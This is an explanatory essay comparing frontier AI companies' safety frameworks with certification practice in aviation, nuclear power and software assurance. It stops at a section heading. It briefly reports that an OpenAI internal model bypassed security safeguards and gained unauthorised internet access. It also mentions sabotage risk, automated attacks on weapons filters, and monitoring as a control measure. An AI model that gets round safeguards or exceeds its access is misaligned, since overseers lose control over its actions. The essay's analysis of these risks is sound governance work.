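# Why a safety framework is not a safety guarantee: engineering, threat modelling and independent audit for advanced AI

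## What a safety framework is and what certified safety requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Today's frontier models write software, answer research questions and operate other programs for users. Their developers expect some of these abilities to create severe risks, because a model that helps a biologist could also help someone who wants to make a weapon.

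A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy covers a whole organisation and applies partly to models that do not exist yet. Certification, by contrast, is a formal decision by a recognised body that a defined system meets defined requirements. A company can have an excellent framework even if none of its models has been certified.

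### How the frameworks came about

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework in September of that year. It later acknowledged that the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each "AI safety level" paired a set of dangerous abilities with the security and release safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which could produce some weapons-related information but too unreliably to be useful. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. The company put off defining level 4 until it reached level 3, and compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it".

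Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It also conceded that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the commitments set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks and to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. By December 2025 there were twelve published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

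In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction was "rather negative". They came to view the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred candour about it. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

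Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December. Anthropic (2026) describes it as voluntary. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on such frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

### What a framework usually contains

Most frameworks start from a short list of risk categories. The three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Some companies add large-scale manipulation or loss of control over the AI.

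For each category, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development for one at the Critical level.

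The main safeguards either protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or limit what users can do with the released model. Weights need protection because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's controls. METR found release safeguards in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven. Nine of the twelve companies had capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing in a way that draws out a model's full abilities, though a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. All twelve frameworks also cover accountability and how the company will update the policy.

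OpenAI applied a capability threshold in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The finding concerns what Astra may be able to do and does not include an estimate of how much harm its release would cause.

The other case concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold can be met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. In the policy's worked example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the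 threshold, based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about where the company's research is heading and the other is about a single model. Neither is much help in judging whether Mythos 5.2 is safe to use.

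Outsiders criticise the governance part of a framework most often. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks than before, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

The older safety-critical industries have terms for the work that comes between a policy and a certificate. To see how these terms differ, suppose a company offers an online AI assistant to anyone with a free account, and the worry is that someone will use it to make a biological weapon.

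A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as an AI assistant having expert knowledge of pathogens and a filter that misses questions in less common languages. A threat is a person or group with the intent and means to exploit a hazard. A hazard can cause harm without a threat, as when an AI agent with permission to delete files wipes a hospital's records by mistake. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place, and risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation or regulator will accept.

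Verification checks that engineers built the system to its requirements, and validation checks that those were the right requirements. Suppose the company requires its filter to block 99 of every 100 questions in a fixed test set. If the filter does so, the company has verified it. But an attacker may be able to split one dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones, none of which resembles anything in the set. In that case the requirement was wrong, and further verification would not reveal it.

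Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. In an independent audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. The audit produces findings rather than the yes-or-no decision that certification gives.

No industry certifies zero risk. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". A certificate means that residual risk is below a stated tolerance, for a defined system in a defined use. If the owner changes the system or puts it to another use, the certificate no longer covers it.

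A risk tolerance can be very strict and still be above zero. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative tolerance under which a system must have less than a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A thousand systems exactly at that limit would together cause, on average, one such event every 10,000 years. It is unclear whether the public would accept that risk from AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) states in a footnote that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is.

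Capability thresholds do not fill this gap. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts them with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company might decide that its system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal cyber damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as the more principled approach, but using them requires someone to estimate the likelihood.

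### From a principle to a certificate

Certified safety requires seven things: a principle, a measurable requirement, an engineered safeguard, evidence, an independent check, an authority that can refuse certification, and surveillance once the system is in use. For the free assistant, the principle could be "the system must not cause serious harm."

An engineer can't build to the sentence as a principle, because it leaves open whether a single death is serious harm and whether the assistant "causes" an attack that a person carries out with its help. Anthropic settled these points in 2023 by limiting its policy to large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A fraud that ruined ten thousand families would fall outside that definition. Where to draw the line is a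 choice about values, and someone needs the legitimate authority to make it.

The 10⁻⁷ figure would turn the principle into a measurable requirement, but someone would still have to decide who sets the figure and whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If twenty companies each ran the full permitted risk, the public would face roughly twenty times the risk that any one company reported. Current frameworks are seldom specific enough to raise this problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found risk tolerances that used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and every company scored below 25% on this point.

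Next, engineers need to know how good a safeguard has to be. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts at misuse per year, *s* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and *h* the chance that the assistant's help then turns the attempt into a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about *a* × *s* × *h* when that number is small. With invented values of ten attempts a year and *h* = 0.01, meeting a target of 10⁻⁷ a year means the safeguards may fail in at most one attempt in a million, since 10 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷. If there are actually a thousand attempts a year, the same safeguards miss the target by a factor of a hundred. So the company has to commit to estimates about attackers, who adapt, as well as about its own product. Anthropic states that it expects its protections against chemical and biological misuse to keep meeting the standard it recommends, but that it "cannot make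 guarantees".

Evidence for the assistant might include a report on how the company searched for risks, the results of capability tests with the scripts that produced them, and a report from outside experts who tried to break the safeguards. How much of this evidence is enough remains undecided. A thousand failed attacks on the filter are reassuring, but they cannot by themselves establish a failure rate of one in a million, and the experts may have been less inventive than a determined attacker.

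An independent check requires a checker with access, competence and stated criteria. Anthropic plans to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also provides for outside review of its risk reports, which assess the current risk from its models and explain why it is going ahead. At a minimum, it will obtain a full review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company calls this practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist. Nobody has yet settled, then, who would check the free assistant or what would count as failing.

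Somebody must also be able to refuse permission to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. When the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. On 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause was costly, and it counts in favour of the company's seriousness, but the company can also decide for itself when to resume. Under certification, the power to refuse lies with a body other than the one that wants to sell the product.

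Finally, approval has to lapse when the facts behind it change. Users find new ways to prompt a model, and developers connect it to new tools or train it further. Buhl and colleagues' example includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of extra training. After that, the developer must make its argument again. Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months. Neither arrangement specifies which incidents, or how many, would take the assistant off the market.

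### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The company has a safety policy", "the company followed its policy" and "the system is safe enough" are separate claims that need different evidence. Anyone can confirm that a policy exists by reading the company's website. A reviewer needs internal records to find out whether the company followed it. Showing that the system is safe enough requires an argument about that particular system and its use.

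A company can break its policy without much effect on safety. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original policy and listed several shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of the shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the delay. The weak testing is more serious, because the models may have been more capable than the results suggested, and the only risk assessment reported is Anthropic's own.

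Anthropic's current policy commits it to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and explaining why the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund point out that the policy therefore allows Anthropic to conclude in a risk report that the risk is unacceptably high and still defend the release.

This is why Buhl and colleagues argue that proof of compliance is not enough to show that a system is safe. The developer must also justify the framework itself by explaining why the thresholds are set where they are and why a system below them is safe enough to release as planned.

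## Checking what a framework commits a company to

Companies spread their commitments across a framework's tables, footnotes and appendices, and sometimes across other documents. To find out what a company has committed to do, a reader can look for the answers to six questions.

1. How much risk will the company accept? A full answer gives a likelihood and a severity. A company that gives neither still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to guess it from the safeguards.
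2. Which capability thresholds call for stronger safeguards, and could the company tell in time that a model had crossed one?
3. What safeguard goes with each threshold, and how well must it work?
4. Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough?
5. What must the company do if the safeguard is not ready?
6. Who can change these answers, and how much notice must they give?

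In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a company picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable test of its safeguard, then promises that if the danger reaches a set threshold, the safeguard will reach a matching one. With invented numbers, a company might promise that if novices using the model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices without it, its filter will stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get that help. The company also needs a reason to think that a filter this good keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, and nobody can check that reason unless the company has stated its tolerance.

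It is hard for a company to notice in time that it has crossed a threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, a change Zinner found by comparing successive versions of the company's prospectus.

### One threshold read closely

A single framework can be specific on some points and vague on others. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets a threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The policy does not define how much help is significant.

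It gives no numerical tolerance either. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Under that wording, a rise in the yearly chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 could count as significant because the chance doubled, or as insignificant because it rose by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

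Anthropic makes a firmer commitment about the safeguard, promising filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Someone with access could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new filters. Anthropic also lists access controls for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways round the filters, but adds that "specifics may change".

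Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. No clause for this threshold obliges them to withdraw the model if the protections fall short. The company has to report noteworthy departures from the practices it has described, generally in its next risk report. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

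### How wording weakens a commitment

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps such as pausing development. A company that writes "we will pause training if the filter fails the test" breaks its word if the filter fails and training continues. Changing "will pause" to "may consider pausing" removes the commitment, because the company keeps its word even if it never considers a pause. "We will pause training as appropriate" binds the company only once someone, usually an employee, has judged a pause appropriate.

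California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but a developer can hardly violate a commitment that permits every course of action.

Anthropic's policy contains both firm and soft wording. The company will publish its risk reports on a fixed schedule and show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. People would notice if it broke these commitments. But if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic "will make a significant effort" to match it but "will not necessarily delay" development. In situations that the policy does not list, the company "would strongly consider pausing". The firm wording mostly covers procedure, while the soft wording mostly covers stopping development, which would cost the company more.

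### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

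Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 60% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 40%, they average 30% and 20%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each would average 50%. On the study's actual criteria, combining the best practices gave a score of 51%, almost three times the median.

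| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but copying would take them only to 28% in risk analysis, because none of them analyses risk well yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

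Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. They test for dangers already on their lists, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and few describe a process for finding others. Every company scored poorly on risk tolerance. For loss of control over AI, companies mostly described open research questions instead of the safeguards the criteria required. Independent oversight was also weak. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

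The study has limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. They scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. They checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and the scoring was partly subjective. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of this study, and other experts might weight them differently. The authors also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

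Recent events show how far a company's conduct can depart from its framework. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it would delay the first stage of training its next model until January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Nobody could have predicted the delay from the text of version 3.4. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

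Lotz also describes a new commitment that is not in version 3.4. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors. Someone who read only the framework would miss this commitment, and Anthropic could drop it without amending the framework.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic had revised its policy several times before it dropped the promise to pause. According to the changelog in the current version, the October 2024 revision replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also removed a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin, because the company did not think anyone could measure one with confidence. In March 2025 Anthropic stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current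 one. Version 2.2, in May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the company's level 3 security had to withstand.

These changes all reduced what Anthropic had committed to do, and the company gave a reason for each. Some revisions also added requirements. The October 2024 version, for example, introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Williams and Freund compared the old policy with version 3.0, and the table lists the main differences they found.

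| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the model | Anthropic implies that it will pause | No implied commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for a future safety level | A recommendation to the industry |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
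| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one set at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, set at two years of progress in one |
| Existing level 3 protections | In force | Still in force |
| Overall risk assessment | No regular public report on overall risk | Risk reports every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A public roadmap with non-binding goals |

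The old policy was less binding than it looked. From its second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the rewrite, Anthropic's safeguards still depend partly on what competitors do, but it now starts from weaker safeguards than before and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

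The default matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because it then stays in place. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether its competitor clauses apply. One clause commits it to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Laboratories keep their unreleased models secret, so such evidence will be rare.

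Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that he defends the rewrite by stressing how much effort the level 3 protections took and arguing that the very highest security standards are not currently possible. This is a good reason not to promise those standards, but a weaker reason for dropping the pause, since any company can stop training. The case against pausing rests on competition and on Karnofsky's view that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

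Williams and Freund think the competition problem is real, and they compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and reported more, which they prefer. They acknowledge, though, that a published admission of unacceptable risk will not alarm people the way a pause would, and that Anthropic still sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

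The blogger thezvi was less forgiving, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". The charge is hard to prove from the text alone, because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy and had included the footnote. It is stronger as a complaint about trust, since Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

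Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, the company committed to describing each redaction in general terms, but it also stopped sharing the unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. Since the July change, a model can cross it only if AI progress speeds up overall. Suppose AI tools doubled the speed of research, but progress would otherwise have halved because computing power had become scarce. Progress would stay level, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which level progress does not suggest. The definition is coherent, but a company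 could grow more dependent on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold if something else was slowing its progress.

The roadmap has produced at least one result that outsiders can follow. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by January 2027, to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The company had built an automated attack system and compared it with the reward programmes it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The target was not trivial, since Anthropic had rated its confidence in reaching it as only moderate, but the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

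### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the same questions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have left themselves similar room to respond to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to check first that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not set a maximum acceptable likelihood. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

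Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model approaches one, internal governance bodies decide whether to approve the company's response. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

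If clauses of this kind let each company relax its standards when another does, one lapse can lower standards at all of them without anyone breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could collectively weaken standards. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would at least let people see this happening.

The companies also cover different risks. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic has none. Anthropic used to list cyber operations as a capability it was still assessing, but Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped the references without explanation. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking would therefore learn little from Anthropic's framework.

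### Whether commitments should be flexible

Rules written in advance can turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic found early on. Its first policy required a round of testing every three months. The company found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It had also set a threshold for models able to copy themselves and keep running on their own, but later concluded that the ability at that threshold did not call for level 3 safeguards. The company would have kept spending effort in the wrong place if the policy had been rigid.

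Fixed consequences can also tempt a company not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to write a full case showing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

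Anthropic may have replaced a threshold that it could no longer measure, or removed one that it was about to cross. The documents fit both explanations. In the company's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues.

If heavy consequences discourage companies from declaring that they have met a threshold, they should be more willing to do so when the consequences are lighter. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the new automated-research threshold. Under its plan, the consequences are security research, close logging and monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports, with no automatic halt. The timing fits this argument, but the declaration appeared in a share prospectus, and a company has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors whatever its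 safety policy contains. The declaration may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low.

This dispute would be much smaller if companies updated their tests and filters freely but kept a fixed risk tolerance and a fixed duty to stop when risk exceeds it. A new testing interval changes how a company measures risk, whereas dropping a commitment to pause changes what it does when the risk is too high. If the tolerance is stated, outsiders can compare later versions of the framework with it and see any loosening.

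That arrangement would not satisfy Anthropic, which objects to stopping alone, whatever the tolerance. Williams and Freund suggest smaller commitments that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They expect commitments like board approval to burden the company relatively little, and a reviewer with access to budgets and minutes could check whether it had kept them.

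## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine turned principles into certified practice

Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. An aircraft manufacturer must meet safety rules written by a government agency, and it cannot put a new passenger aircraft into service until the agency has approved the design. Aviation regulators also publish much of the reasoning behind their rules, so outsiders can see how principles lead to certification and which steps rest on guesswork.

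### The one-in-a-billion figure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of large passenger aircraft to design their systems so that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" and no single failure can cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on how to comply, describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the working life of all aircraft of a given type. For calculations, the FAA treats this as an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often.

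| Class of failure | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Highest average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

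The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the certification of Concorde, which began in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents at the time, about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all such accidents combined (10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷). Checking the sum of all hazards against this limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹).

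The limit for each possible catastrophic failure, one per billion flight hours, therefore rests on an old accident record and two round guesses. Rushby (2011) derives it differently in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, starting from 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft had a hundred possible failures exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about one catastrophe. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, and on the same assumptions a fleet of 5,000 would suffer about 50.

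The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. It also will not approve a design on the calculation alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable. Engineers must also assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is. For some equipment, such as evacuation slides and emergency lighting, the FAA stopped using probabilities because evacuations vary too much, and it requires specific design features or reliability tests instead.

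### What the software levels demand

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that a program's hazards arise in the system around it, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing what it controls. The manufacturer therefore starts with the aircraft and works out what would happen if each function failed or did something unintended, such as an autopilot pushing the nose down without a command. The severity of the worst result determines the software's assurance level.

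The levels come from DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and that has an identical European version. It sets objectives for planning, writing, testing and tracking software. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 71 objectives at level A and 69 at level B.

| Level | Worst result of a software fault | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must cover the code |
|---|---|---|---|
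| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 or 63, depending on the count | Every statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

To see what the last column means, take a program that should reverse an engine's thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Suppose the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", so that either condition is enough. A tester working to level B could run the program once with both conditions true and once with both false, and it would behave correctly each time. At level A the tester must also run it with only one condition true at a time, and would discover that pulling the lever in mid-air reverses the thrust.

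The developer must document all this. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists 22 kinds of evidence in the standard, including plans, requirements, source code, test results, problem reports and records linking each requirement to its code and tests. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must do more of the checks.

Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a manufacturer that uses DO-178 to seek approval should meet every objective for the software's level, send the main documents to the certification office and provide any other evidence on request. If it later changes the software, it must work out what the change affects and verify those parts again. Companies may propose another method. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which applies in Europe, the alternative must be equally safe and EASA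 must approve it.

### Why a software level is not a failure rate

The standard's objectives for level A software govern how rigorously people develop and check it, and a developer can meet all of them without estimating a failure rate. Meeting them therefore doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, even though level A applies where failures must stay below one in a billion per hour.

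A metal part wears out at a rate engineers can measure, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same inputs and conditions recur. DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator, concludes that "software risks cannot be characterised in terms of likelihood". It instead assesses the worst credible result of a software failure.

Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should make software fit for uses where failure must be rarer. He favours an explanation that other researchers proposed earlier. Level A evidence makes it more likely that the software contains no dangerous fault and so will never fail dangerously. The chance of a dangerous failure is then the chance that such a fault exists multiplied by the chance that software with such a fault fails dangerously. With invented numbers, if the chance of a fault is one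 in 1,000, and faulty software would fail on one use in 1,000, the overall chance is one in a million per use. More rigorous development reduces the chance that a fault exists, but experts have to judge that chance because nobody can measure it for a single program.

DO-178C gives little explanation of why its objectives are enough. Holloway, a NASA researcher, tried to reconstruct the missing argument. He found that only 21 of the 71 level A objectives bear directly on whether the software is correct. Another 36 bear on how far to trust the evidence of correctness, and the remaining 14 set the context. The argument also depends on an assumption unstated in the standard, that correct software is safe, which holds only if the requirements were right.

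Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to faulty requirements and to the hazard analysis behind them, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not handle the failure of a single sensor.

### How Britain licenses nuclear plants

In Britain, anyone who wants to run a nuclear power station needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The licence's 36 standard conditions require the operator, among other things, to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe in its stated operating context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

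The operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case because it knows the plant best and remains responsible for safety. The regulator's specialists then look for weak points, and can ask for more analysis or a different design. They can also stop the operator from starting the next stage, such as pouring the reactor's foundations or loading fuel, until they consent. Once the plant is running, the operator has to justify significant changes before making them and review the whole case about every ten years.

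These industries also needed a decision on how much risk was acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby trace Britain's approach back to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. The Health and Safety Executive, then the responsible regulator, later published limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

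A nuclear plant's operator cannot analyse every possible earthquake or flood, so it agrees with the regulator on a "design basis", a set of worst credible events that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. The choice matters because the plant may have no defence against anything worse.

### Adding up the ways to fail

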